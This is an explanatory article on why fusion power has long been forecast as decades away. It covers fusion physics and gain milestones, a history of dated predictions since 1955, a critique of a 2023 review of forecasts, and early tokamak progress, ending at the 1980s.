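# Fusion power and other technologies forecast as decades away

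## What a fusion forecast predicts

Nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. Physicists and engineers have tried since the 1950s to generate electricity from controlled fusion, and for about as long they have predicted success within a few decades. No fusion power plant exists yet, and the predicted date has moved later many times. Critics of forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) now point to fusion as a warning. Whether the comparison is fair depends partly on what the fusion forecasters were predicting, because "fusion" in a forecast can mean several very different achievements.

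### Fuel, heat and confinement

Most fusion projects plan to use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. When their nuclei get close enough, they fuse into a helium nucleus and release a neutron. These products weigh slightly less than the original pair, and the lost mass becomes energy, as fusion scientist Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). The neutron carries about four-fifths of that energy out of the fuel, where a power plant would capture it as heat. The helium nucleus carries the rest, and because it is electrically charged, it can stay in the fuel and help keep it hot.

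Nuclei are all positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which in practice requires extreme heat. Windridge (2018), in *Nuclear fusion*, gives about 150 million °C for deuterium and tritium, which is still lower than the temperature other fuels need. Hot fuel also radiates energy away, and Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate that below roughly 50 million °C it loses more energy this way than the helium produced by fusion returns to it, however well a machine confines it.

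Besides being hot, the fuel must be dense enough, and keep its heat long enough, for the reactions to release at least as much energy as was used to heat it. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, and it cools at once if it touches a wall.

Researchers have two main ways of dealing with this. In magnetic confinement, magnetic fields keep a thin plasma away from the walls for a relatively long time. The most successful machine of this type is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel wrapped in magnetic coils. A current through the plasma adds a second magnetic field that stops particles drifting outwards, and radio waves or particle beams heat the plasma.

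In inertial confinement, a small fuel capsule is crushed, usually by lasers, so quickly that the fuel fuses before it can fly apart. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, the world's most energetic laser fires into a small metal can, which converts the light into X-rays. The X-rays blow off the outside of the capsule, which drives the rest inwards. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, called this "hot and fast" fusion and the magnetic kind "low and slow".

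### The ladder of milestones

A fusion forecast may refer to any of several stages, from a first reaction in a laboratory to a profitable power station.

| Milestone | What has to happen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled reactions | Fuel fuses in a laboratory machine | Reached decades ago |
| Scientific breakeven | Fusion energy equals the energy delivered to the fuel | Passed with lasers in December 2022, not yet with magnets |
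| Wall-plug gain above 1 | Fusion energy exceeds all the electricity the facility draws | Not reached |
| Demonstration plant | A first plant sends fusion electricity to the grid | None exists |
| Commercial plant | Plants sell fusion electricity at a competitive price | None exists |

Breakeven and wall-plug gain are easy to confuse because both compare energy out with energy in. Scientific gain, written Q, divides the fusion energy by the energy delivered to the fuel or, in laser fusion, to the fuel capsule and the can around it. Breakeven is Q = 1. Wall-plug gain divides the fusion energy by all the electricity the facility uses. On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), so Q was about 1.5. But the lasers needed about 300 megajoules of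 electricity, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), so the wall-plug gain was about 0.01. One of Livermore's scientists acknowledged at the press briefing that "the laser wasn't designed to be efficient", according to Rev's (2022) transcript.

A little arithmetic shows how far above breakeven a power plant must climb. Suppose it puts one unit of heating into the fuel. It gets back that unit plus Q units of fusion energy, all as heat, and a steam turbine turns about 40 per cent of the heat into electricity. Producing the original unit of heating takes electricity too. On the typical efficiencies that Wurzel and Hsu list, a laser plant spends 10 units of electricity for each unit of laser light, and a magnetic plant spends about 1.4 for each unit of heating. The plant can run its own heating system when

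0.4 × (Q + 1) = electricity spent per unit of heating.

This gives Q = 24 for the laser plant and about 2.6 for the magnetic plant. At those values, neither plant would have any electricity left to sell. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power requires a Q of about 20 for magnetic plants and about 100 for laser plants. The best laser result in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) is a Q of 4.13, from April 2025.

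A demonstration plant needs more than gain. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory in California pointed out that the National Ignition Facility fires one to three times a day, while a laser power plant would have to fire about ten times a second. A plant must also make its own tritium, at rates nobody has demonstrated, and its parts must survive years of radiation and heat.

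The word "ignition" adds to the confusion because its meaning varies. In a magnetic machine, it normally means that fusion reactions keep the fuel hot without outside heating. In laser fusion, it can mean a burn that starts in the centre of the capsule and spreads, or Q above 1, the definition the US National Academies adopted in 1997. Wurzel and Hsu therefore give the National Ignition Facility two ignition dates, August 2021 for the spreading burn and December 2022 for breakeven. Announcements of records also need careful reading. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) describes how the Canadian company General Fusion announced a "world first" in October 2026 after heating plasma past about 12 million degrees. That temperature is roughly a quarter of the 50-million-degree floor.

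A forecast can be right on one point and wrong on another. The Wilson Quarterly's *On Fire for Fusion* summarizes a 1996 article by three fusion scientists, William Hogan, Roger Bangerter and Charles Verdon. They expected ignition by 2005, using between one and two megajoules of laser energy, with commercial power possible two decades later. They were almost exactly right about the energy, but ignition came in 2022, 17 years later than they expected, and in 2025 wall-plug gain was still far below 1. Their twenty-year gap between ignition and commercial power may still prove correct, since twenty years from ignition is 2042.

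### The joke

The usual summary of this history is that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Nobody seems to know who said it first. The earliest printed example in Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* is from BusinessWeek in 1990, where the physicist Robert L. Park cited it as an existing saying and added that the figure now looked more like 60. Popik traces its form to an older remark that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be. A Gizmodo reporter also looked for the origin but found only one researcher's memory of a fifty-year figure from the 1960s and a 1986 conference panel that spoke of 25 to 30 years.

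The number of years in the joke about fusion varies with the teller. The Wilson Quarterly's summary gives twenty. A magazine writer who had once reported on the American fusion laboratories said forty in ITER's *God's big fix—reloaded*, an interview on the website of the international tokamak under construction in France. Thirty has some basis in print. A 1968 report was headlined "Power within 30 years", according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. In 1987 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that scientists needed another 30 years and bigger budgets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). But the office meant 30 years to find out whether fusion could fulfil its promise, which is a much weaker claim than a power station in 30 years. The joke omits such distinctions, so it is poor evidence of what anyone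 forecast.

### Three explanations for the delay

People who have worked on fusion give three main reasons why it is late, and each would leave different traces in the record.

One explanation is that the physics turned out to be harder than anyone could have known. Livermore's laser programme began in the 1960s with an estimate by the physicist John Nuckolls that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough, but it took two million. In magnetic confinement, early magnetic "bottles" unexpectedly leaked plasma, as San Diego Reader's 1983 profile of the engineer Bob Bussard, *General Atomics' local competitor in the race for fusion*, recounts. In 1982 researchers found that plasma can switch into a state that holds heat much better, but only recently did a Swiss team publish a model that reliably predicts how much heating triggers the switch, according to Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally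 Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*. If physics is the main cause, estimates of what fusion requires should have grown as experiments went on, delays should follow the discovery of particular obstacles, and even well-funded projects should run late.

According to the funding explanation, the old forecasts assumed government funding that did not arrive. Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* blames funding "at a sub-critical level" and describes how money surged after the energy crisis of the 1970s, then collapsed when oil prices fell in the late 1980s. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded the fusion company Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo that many colleagues left the field for good when funding was scarce, taking their practical experience with them. If the explanation is right, the original forecasts should name a budget, and their dates should hold when the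 money arrives in full and slip when it falls short. A fully funded project that still ran years late would be evidence against it. People who make this argument often work in fusion and would benefit from larger budgets, which is a reason to check the budgets themselves.

The remaining possible explanation for the errors is optimism. It may be honest, since people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar ones ran late, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. It may also be self-interested, since a near date attracts money more easily than a distant one. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022), after 60 years in plasma physics, suspects that enthusiasm shapes predictions more than the available facts do while a technology is still at an exploratory stage. If optimism is the cause, nearly all the wrong dates should be too early,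 people with a stake in a project should give earlier dates than outsiders, and technologies with quite different physics and budgets should slip in much the same way. Turchi remembers people telling the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

These causes can reinforce one another. Optimism about the physics leads to a budget that is too small, and the result then looks like a shortage of money. Harder physics calls for larger machines, which cost more and take longer to replace when they fall short. Paul Thomas was at the European tokamak JET in 1988, when he and a colleague expected the next generation of experiments to ignite. Thirty years later, he told Windridge that the field had underestimated both the scale of the task and the difficulty of getting funds, a remark that includes all three explanations. The most useful evidence will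 therefore come from cases that separate them, such as forecasts by people with nothing to gain and projects that received their full budgets.

### Horizon and slippage rate

Comparing forecasts from different decades takes two measures. The horizon, h, is the number of years between the day someone makes a forecast and the arrival date it gives. A forecast made in 1990 for 2020 has a horizon of 30 years. The slippage rate, R, measures how fast the predicted date moves:

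R = (change in predicted date) / (years elapsed between forecasts)

If R is 0, the forecast date stays the same. If R is 1, the date moves one year later every year, so the technology stays equally far away. If R is negative, the date moves earlier.

Suppose R stays constant. Each year the calendar advances by one year and the predicted date by R years, so the horizon shrinks by 1 − R. A horizon of h years then takes this long to run out:

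true wait = h / (1 − R)

An imaginary laboratory announces in 2000 that its reactor will be ready in 20 years, and the date then slips by half a year every year.

| Year of forecast | Predicted date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2020 | 20 years |
| 2010 | 2025 | 15 years |
| 2020 | 2030 | 10 years |
| 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| 2040 | 2040 | 0 |

The reactor arrives after 20 / (1 − 0.5) = 40 years. Every forecast before the last was too early, even though the laboratory was getting closer all the time. A record of missed dates is therefore not enough to show that a technology will never arrive. If R is 1, the horizon stays at 20 years and the reactor never arrives. When R is close to 1, small differences in it change the wait greatly. A 20-year horizon means a wait of 100 years if R is 0.8 and 200 years if R is 0.9.

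The joke describes R = 1, but Turchi remembers the promised wait growing. In his account, it always equalled the age of the research programmes: 10 years at first, 20 once they had run for 20 years, and 30 once they had run for 30. Each decade of work moved the promised date two decades later, so R was 2.

A forecaster with a low R can still be wrong. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted fusion electricity in about two decades. According to a story in Modern Power Systems, when he was asked again a couple of years later, he answered "Twenty minus two". His R was 0 because he kept to the same date, but that date was wrong. The formula gives the true wait only if the forecasts keep slipping at the same rate until the technology arrives, and two early forecasts are not enough to establish that they will.

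Both forecasts must also refer to the same milestone. If one person predicts in 2000 that breakeven will come by 2020, and another predicts in 2010 that a commercial plant will open by 2040, treating the two milestones as one gives R = 2, although neither person has changed their forecast.

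## Dated predictions of fusion power since 1955

The first famous announcement about controlled fusion came in March 1951, when Juan Perón, the president of Argentina, claimed that the physicist Ronald Richter had released atomic energy in a controlled way, at millions of degrees and without uranium. The claim was false, but according to a 2008 anniversary booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it stimulated research in the Soviet Union and the United States. Dated forecasts of fusion power began in 1955.

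### The record from Geneva to the road maps

When Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955, he predicted that scientists would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. He was reasoning from fission, since Enrico Fermi had started the first reactor less than fifteen years earlier and power stations were already being built. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported the prediction as useful electric power by 1975, and a later anecdote in Modern Power Systems also says he promised electricity. In the speech he promised only a method, but he added that it would solve the world's energy problem forever, so the misreading is understandable. When reporters told him that other scientists found his prediction optimistic, he insisted that he was being conservative.

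Whether Bhabha was right depends on which of these milestones one picks. By 1975 researchers could make fuel fuse in laboratory machines, and an IAEA speaker defended the forecast as true "in some sense" shortly before Bhabha's centenary in 2009. By the standard Time's readers would have applied, the forecast was wrong, because no machine had reached breakeven by 1975, let alone powered a house.

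John Cockcroft, who led Britain's atomic research, gave a more careful estimate at the next Geneva conference, in September 1958. Earlier that year he had told the press he was "90 per cent certain" that a British machine called ZETA had produced fusion, but the neutrons that had persuaded him came from instabilities in the plasma. In his closing summary at Geneva, he endorsed his colleague Peter Thonemann's view that breakeven might take ten years, and said it would probably take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. The Hungarian-American physicist Edward Teller expected a longer wait, with fusion energy in use before the end of the century.

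In 1968 the nuclear engineer David Rose predicted that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might then need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. Science News reported this under a headline about power within 30 years, but his two stages add up to 25 to 35 years, or 1993 to 2003. A 1976 US plan and a 1980 Act of Congress later set official target dates that depended on budgets.

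*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) lists 45 sources from after 1985, with the wording of each forecast. The earliest is a panel discussion published in 1986 by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in which commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away". This sounds more like a complaint about forecasts than a forecast. A committee under the physicist John Holdren predicted in 1989 that large-scale commercial use would come no earlier than 2015, and probably in 2030 or later, which events have not yet contradicted.

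In the early 1990s William Happer, the research director at the US Department of Energy, hoped for a demonstration fusion plant by about 2025, a date that has now passed, and a commercial one by about 2040. The book chapter *Nuclear Fusion: Boundless Optimism and Limited Energy* calls this his most optimistic goal.

European forecasts in the following years still put the first fusion electricity about 30 years away. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009), a sceptical review, quotes a BBC report in which ITER promised fusion electricity on the grid within 30 years. In 2010, *The path to fusion power* forecast a prototype power station in 30 years and commercial power at least ten years after that, but conceded that the early estimates had been far too optimistic. A 2012 European road map set 2050 as the date for fusion electricity, and by 2015 *Nuclear power in the 21st century* discussed fusion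 among the options beyond 2050. The 2019 account of the European road map scheduled the demonstration plant to start operating "in the 2050s".

Takeda and colleagues treat both European road maps as pointing to 2050, which makes the slippage rate zero. But the later road map's vaguer wording, "in the 2050s", could mean any year up to 2059. If it means 2059, the date moved nine years in seven, a rate of about 1.3. The wording is too vague to show how much, if at all, the date slipped.

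In 2020 a US government advisory committee set the goal of a pilot plant by the 2040s, and in 2021 the US National Academies laid out steps to start construction by 2035 and have the plant running by 2040. Britain's Spherical Tokamak for Energy Production (STEP) programme also aims for 2040. Researchers in Japan have spoken of a fusion generator no later than the 2050s.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Predicted date | Horizon (years) |
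|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | A method of controlled release | By 1975 | 20 |
| 1958 | Thonemann and Cockcroft | Breakeven | About 1968 | 10 |
| 1958 | Thonemann and Cockcroft | Knowing whether an economic plant is practicable | 1978 or later | 20 or more |
| 1968 | Rose | Power on the grid | 1993–2003 | 25–35 |
| 1989 | Holdren's committee | Large-scale commercial use | Probably 2030 or later | 41 or more |
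| About 1992 | Happer | Demonstration plant | About 2025 | 33 |
| About 1992 | Happer | Commercial plant | About 2040 | 48 |
| 2010 | *The path to fusion power* | Prototype plant on the grid | By 2040 | 30 |
| 2012 | European road map | Fusion electricity | By 2050 | 38 |
| 2019 | European road map | Demonstration plant starts operating | 2050s | 31–40 |
| 2021 | US National Academies | Pilot plant running | By 2040 | 19 |
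| 2022 | STEP | Plant operating | By 2040 | 18 |

Three American forecasts in the table are for roughly the same milestone, a first plant that supplies electricity. The date moved 27 years in about 24 between Rose's forecast (midpoint 1998) and Happer's (2025), a slippage rate of 1.1. It moved another 15 years in about 29 between Happer's forecast and the National Academies' (2040), a rate of 0.5. The second rate is probably too low, because a pilot plant is usually smaller and less demanding than a demonstration plant. Even so, first-plant dates seem to have slipped more slowly since the early 1990s than before.

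### A review of 45 sources

Takeda, Keeley and Managi, then at Kyushu University in Japan, wanted to test the thirty-year joke against what scientists had published. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for terms such as "fusion energy" combined with phrases such as "years away", "how many years" and "realistic", and followed references to find more sources. After screening, they kept 45 sources, including journal papers, technical reports and magazine articles. They recorded how many years away each source put fusion, using the midpoint when a source gave a range, and judged from context whether the author meant a first plant on the grid or a commercial plant. They collected 23 estimates for a first plant and 26 for a commercial one, because a few sources gave both.

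The researchers acknowledge that their review was not systematic. The question was too vague for a strict protocol, they could not be sure of finding every relevant publication, and they expected many of the statements to reflect opinion more than assessment.

They first fitted straight lines, which assume that the horizon changes by the same amount every year. In these fits, the horizon for a first plant shrank by about a quarter of a year per year (a slippage rate of 0.75), and the horizon for commercial plants by 0.43 (a rate of 0.57). Their text is inconsistent about which slope is which. It gives −0.4319 for first power generation and −0.2521 for commercialization, but the next sentence says that expectations shortened by 2.5 years a decade for the first plant and by 4.3 for commercial plants. Their regression table supports the second version, as does a straight line through the 23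 first-plant horizons in their list, which has a slope of −0.252.

Neither slope is statistically significant. If expectations had no trend, chance would produce a line at least as steep about one time in five for first plants and one in six for commercial plants. Curves fit the data better and are statistically significant. The paper describes both as cubic, although its table shows a quadratic for first plants. Both curves rise and then fall. The expected wait peaked at 29.2 years in 2006 for the first plant and at 53.0 years in 2001 for commercial plants. The paper links the later decline to strong results from the tokamaks JET and JT-60 in the late 1990s and to large public projects and private companies around 2010, but says the data cannot establish the cause.

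The paper summarizes the first-plant curve in four numbers: fusion was predicted to be 19.3 years away thirty years before publication, 28.3 twenty years before, 27.8 ten years before, and 17.8 at publication in 2023. Adding each number to the year it refers to gives the predicted date.

| Year | Horizon (years) | Predicted date | Slippage rate since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | |
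| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | 1.9 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | 0.95 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | 0 |

(The numbers match the fitted curve at 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, which would make every date a year earlier and leave the pattern the same.)

The predicted date for fusion power moved later for two decades, then held steady over the last one. The paper concludes that the joke about fusion always being decades away is "proven wrong, technically speaking" and that progress is accelerating. The last decade does look better, but the predicted date has not yet moved earlier.

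None of the dates these trends give for fusion's arrival deserves any confidence, because they depend almost entirely on which line one extends. If the 17.8-year horizon for the first plant shrinks by 0.25 years annually, the slope for first-plant predictions, it reaches zero in 71 years, in 2094. Using the 0.43 slope for commercial plants instead gives about 41 years, or 2064, but combines figures for two different milestones. The curve that fits best reaches zero in about 2031. Extending the two straight lines oddly puts commercial plants in about 2100 and the first plant about five years later.

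Part of the problem is that only one first-plant horizon in the list dates from before 2000, a 1989 Livermore report in which fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". The phrase is in the past tense, so it may describe an earlier view. The figure of 19.3 years for the early 1990s, and therefore the predicted date of 2012, rests largely on this entry. Leaving it out more than doubles the slope for first plants, from −0.25 to −0.57, and makes it statistically significant. This would strengthen the paper's case that expectations have improved, but the result is fragile because it changes so much with one quotation.

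Eleven of the 26 commercial horizons are versions of the joke that fusion is always decades away, one of them from a 2018 chapter that Takeda co-wrote. A search for "years away" tends to find such jokes. The paper's rationale for including them is that a writer who repeats the figure probably shares the sentiment, but it also records a 2011 book that set out "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away" as a forecast of 50 years. Without the eleven jokes, the slope steepens to about −0.6, but it is based on only 15 entries and is still not significant. The first-plant forecasts also include a date of 2035 for the first burning plasma, which is a different milestone, and the paper counts a 2005 remark that commercial power was "another fifty years away" twice, once as 50 years and once as 70.

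Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, reuse these forecasts, add others up to 2025 and draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They plot the date each forecast predicted against the year it was made. Fusion arrives where the trend meets the diagonal on which the two years are equal. They see no sign that conventional magnetic fusion will reach that point in the foreseeable future, but they write that they would be surprised if a reactor unrelated to ITER were not operating before 2039.

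Both sides have a stake in the matter. Takeda co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, a fusion engineering company, as he told Gizmodo. Rafelski holds patents related to alternative forms of fusion, and he and Steinmetz regard ITER as an obstacle to such approaches. There are too few usable forecasts to rule out either reading.

### When the wait equals the programme's age

Turchi remembered the remaining wait for fusion as equal to the age of the research programme, and the dated predictions allow a rough check of that pattern. The US Atomic Energy Commission began its secret fusion programme, Project Sherwood, in 1951. When Rose made his forecast, the programme was 17 years old, and he expected a wait of 25 to 35 years. By about 1992 it was 41 years old, and Happer's commercial date was 48 years away. *Boundless Optimism and Limited Energy* made the same observation at the time, describing a programme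 that had run for forty years and was still more than forty years from commercial reality.

The pattern has since broken down. In 2022 the programme was 71 years old, but the two forecasts from that year in the Takeda list put commercial fusion 18 and 28 years away. Turchi's own figure that year was more than 50 years. Forecasters may now have better information than they had in 1992, or they may have become too optimistic again. The pattern cannot show which is true, only how far current targets depart from past experience.

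Turchi called fusion a self-similar problem, one in which the only timescale is the time that has already passed. If a forecaster knows only how long a project has gone on, and assumes that the chance of it lasting longer than t years is proportional to 1/t, then half of the projects that reach age t will reach age 2t. The median remaining wait therefore equals the project's current age.

A forecaster can escape this rule by finding some other measure of progress. Turchi thinks this was possible for electric rocket engines because engineers could frequently build and test new versions and learn how fast the technology was improving. Fusion machines have mostly been too large and expensive for that. He sees some hope in start-ups with smaller and cheaper designs.

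### The radioactive atom

A forecast that always gives the same horizon can be rational. An atom of promethium-145, for example, has a half-life of about 17.7 years, very close to the current horizon for fusion. This means it has an even chance of decaying within the next 17.7 years. If it has not decayed after 50 years, the correct forecast is still 17.7 years, because its chance of decaying each year stays the same. Some defenders of fusion forecasts argue that a breakthrough could be like this. If researchers faced the same chance of success every year, the predicted date would recede without anyone having made a mistake.

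The argument can be tested with Bhabha's two decades. If the median wait has been 20 years ever since 1955, the chance of still waiting after t years is

P(still waiting) = 2^(−t/20).

With a constant median of 20 years, the chance that fusion power has still not arrived after 70 years is 2^(−3.5), or about 9 per cent. The chance is 20 per cent with a median of 30 years, 38 per cent with 50 years, and below 1 per cent with 10 years. The long wait by itself is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster who kept saying 30 years, but fairly strong evidence against one who kept saying 10.

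Physicists can measure the half-life of promethium by watching many atoms decay, but fusion research has only one history from which to estimate the yearly chance of success. That estimate is therefore a guess, and a long wait should change it. Suppose someone in 1955 thought it equally likely that the true median wait was 20 years or 100 years. Seventy years without a power plant are about seven times as likely under the second assumption as under the first. By 2025 this person should favour the slower rate by seven to one, and their overall median wait should have grown from about 40 years to more than 80. A forecaster who was unsure of the rate could reasonably keep predicting the same remaining wait only if good news from the laboratories had offset the lack of a power plant decade after decade.

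The comparison also does not suit the forecasts that matter most, because they describe work done in stages, and an atom has no stages to complete. Thonemann and Cockcroft described two stages, and the European road maps set out a sequence of machines. The remaining time should shrink as engineers complete each stage. If it does not, either a stage has taken longer than they expected or they have discovered new ones. A constant yearly chance might describe a field that is waiting for an idea, which is arguably how Bhabha saw fusion in 1955, but planners cannot use it to excuse a missed construction date.

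### What the famous quotations leave out

In the same week that Bhabha promised a method within two decades, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the problem was "unprecedented in difficulty" and that he could not attempt to predict when anyone would solve it, according to the newspaper report *Harnessing H-Power*. Because he gave no date, a review of dated forecasts cannot include his statement. The American physicist Richard Post had warned before the 1958 conference that some of his colleagues would call the problem impossible, according to Europhysics News (2008).

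Some people inside the organizations that promoted fusion were similarly cautious. After the 1958 conference, a deputy director of the IAEA wrote in an internal memorandum that "industrial fusion" was very far away, if any existing line of research succeeded at all. When the agency launched the journal *Nuclear Fusion* in 1960, its director general, Sterling Cole, wrote the foreword. In *50 years of Nuclear Fusion are free*, Johnston (2011) was surprised by its cautious tone. An assessment from the US National Academies gave only a lower limit, "at least two decades, perhaps much longer", and added that nobody could judge fusion's prospects with confidence before doing the work. Counting only the statements with a specific date makes the field look more confident than it was.

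People also drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. The headline over Rose's forecast left out his "might" and the five years before full-scale development. The 2010 forecast in *The path to fusion power* assumed no major surprises and a properly organized and funded programme. If governments did not fund the programme properly, the forecast was not tested. Such a condition is reasonable, but it makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong, because people can blame almost any delay on an unmet condition.

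Some forecasts have also been repeated years later with the same number of years remaining. In their 2005 book on fusion, Garry McCracken and Peter Stott wrote that a power plant could be supplying the grid "within 30 years". They used the same phrase in the second edition in 2012. The predicted date thus moved from 2035 to 2042 without any new argument, a slippage rate of exactly 1 year per year. Similarly, Takeda told Gizmodo in May 2026 that "now scientists believe fusion energy is only 17.8 years away", repeating the figure from his 2023 review. That figure implies 2041 if counted from 2023 and 2044 if counted from 2026.

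## What fusion experiments measured

If difficult physics delayed fusion, progress should have stalled at particular obstacles, and physicists' estimates of the machine they needed should have grown. Both predictions are easier to check in fusion than in most fields because researchers have measured their experiments against the same conditions since 1955.

### The Lawson criteria

That year John Lawson, an engineer at Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory, calculated the conditions fusion fuel must meet to yield useful energy. Whether it meets them depends on its density (n), temperature (T) and energy confinement time (τ), which is how long the fuel would take to lose as much heat as it contains. Dean explains in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* that two nuclei that approach each other are about a thousand times more likely to scatter than to fuse, so nuclei need time for many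 collisions.

Wurzel and Hsu derive the conditions by balancing heating against cooling. In a magnetic machine, each cubic metre of fuel contains heat equal to 3nT, so it leaks heat at a rate of 3nT/τ. It also radiates energy at a rate proportional to n²√T. Fusion produces power proportional to n², and the helium leaves a fifth of that power in the fuel. Outside heating has to supply the rest, and by the definition of gain it equals the fusion power divided by Q. The temperature holds steady when

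(1/5 + 1/Q) × fusion power = radiation + 3nT/τ.

Dividing each term by n² removes the density from all of them except the leak, which becomes 3T/(nτ). Each value of Q therefore requires a specific value of nτ at a given temperature.

Multiplying nτ by the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (1 keV is about 11.6 million °C) gives the triple product. For deuterium and tritium, the smallest triple product that gives breakeven is about 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³, at 14 keV (160 million °C). Ignition, where the helium supplies all the heating, needs about six times as much, 2.9 × 10²¹, because the bracket in the equation falls from 1.2 at breakeven to 0.2 at ignition. With 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a typical density for a tokamak, the fuel has to hold its heat for a third of a second to break even and two seconds to ignite. These values are for a pure plasma that is equally hot throughout and absorbs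 all its heating, so real machines need more.

Fuel that is twice as dense needs a confinement time only half as long, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for a low temperature. Radiation and helium heating both grow with the square of the density, so compressing cold fuel raises the loss as fast as the gain, and below 4.3 keV (the 50-million-degree floor) the loss is always larger. In 2018 the MagLIF experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, which squeezes magnetized fuel with an electric current, reached a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹, more than twice the minimum for breakeven. But its fuel was at only 2.6 keV, far too cold to break even. Wurzel and Hsu advise readers to check the temperature behind any triple-product claim. They also warn that people promoting a design sometimes inflate the product by using the length of the pulse instead of the confinement time.

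### Leaks, ZETA and the first tokamaks

Lawson's conditions have barely changed in seventy years. Early forecasters did not know how quickly plasma would escape from a magnetic field, since Lawson had not addressed that question.

In the simplest theory, a charged particle spirals around a magnetic field line and moves to the next line only when it collides with something. Doubling the field should then cut the leak to a quarter, and hotter plasma should leak less because its particles collide less often. But during the Second World War the American physicist David Bohm had seen plasma escape much faster in equipment for separating uranium. He proposed a rule of thumb, now called Bohm diffusion, in which the leak gets worse as the plasma gets hotter and doubling the field only halves it:

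D = T / (16B),

where T is in electronvolts, the magnetic field B is in teslas, and D is in square metres per second. At 14 keV and 5 teslas, D is 175. A plasma with a radius of 1 metre would lose its heat in roughly 1/175 of a second, about sixty times too fast for breakeven. To hold it for the two seconds that ignition requires, the radius would have to be nearly 19 metres.

Through much of the 1960s, Princeton's stellarators, which hold plasma in a ring with external coils alone, lost plasma at about Bohm's rate. The largest, Model C, held its heat for a ten-thousandth of a second, according to Wurzel and Hsu's data. Dean, who ran the US government's magnetic fusion systems division in the 1970s, writes that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified their research in 1958 because plasma had proved much harder to contain than scientists had hoped.

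The British ZETA machine, whose neutrons Cockcroft misinterpreted that year, had the same problem. Wurzel and Hsu put its plasma at about 1 million °C, a fiftieth of the minimum temperature, with a triple product 500,000 times too small for breakeven. Physicists at Harwell found the mistake by measuring the energy of neutrons emitted in opposite directions. A uniformly hot plasma would emit neutrons of the same energy in every direction, but ZETA's were more energetic in one direction along the current. Instabilities had accelerated a small number of nuclei, which produced the neutrons while the rest of the plasma stayed relatively cold.

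In 1968 Lev Artsimovich reported that the plasma in T-3, a Soviet tokamak in Moscow, had reached about 10 million °C and held its heat tens of times longer than Bohm's rule allowed. Many Western physicists doubted him, partly because his team had inferred the temperature indirectly. Artsimovich invited a group from Britain's Culham laboratory to measure it. In 1969 they fired a laser through the plasma, where electrons scattered the light. Faster electrons spread the light over a wider range of wavelengths, so the group could calculate the electrons' temperature from the spread. The British measurements confirmed the Soviet ones.

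T-3 held its heat for three thousandths of a second, thirty times longer than Model C. Princeton soon converted Model C into a tokamak, and Dean describes an "international stampede" to build more.

This episode is the best evidence that physics caused the early delay. Thonemann and Cockcroft suggested in 1958 that breakeven might take ten years. A decade later, the best tokamak's triple product was still about 23,000 times lower than required. More money alone would probably not have closed that gap, because nobody knew which shape of magnetic field to spend it on.

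### The records of the 1990s

Once physicists had settled on the tokamak, progress was fast.

| Year | Machine | Temperature (million °C) | Confinement time (seconds) | Triple product (10¹⁸ keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA (Britain) | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 3.5 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 1976 | PLT (Princeton) | 18 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| 1984 | Alcator C (MIT) | 17 | 0.05 | 120 |
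| 1991 | JET (European, in Britain) | 220 | 0.8 | 610 |
| 1995 | TFTR (Princeton) | 500 | 0.28 | 790 |
| 2021 | JET | 130 | 0.23 | 220 |
| | *Ideal minimum for breakeven* | 160 | | 460 |
| | *Ideal minimum for ignition* | 160 | | 2,900 |

The temperatures come from Wurzel and Hsu's compilation and are those of the nuclei at the centre of the plasma. The triple product grew about 40,000-fold between T-3 and TFTR, doubling roughly every 20 months.

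Around 1980, physicists found that plasma held its heat less well the harder they heated it. In 1982, researchers discovered a state of high confinement that made up for much of this loss. The discovery was lucky, because no theory had predicted it.

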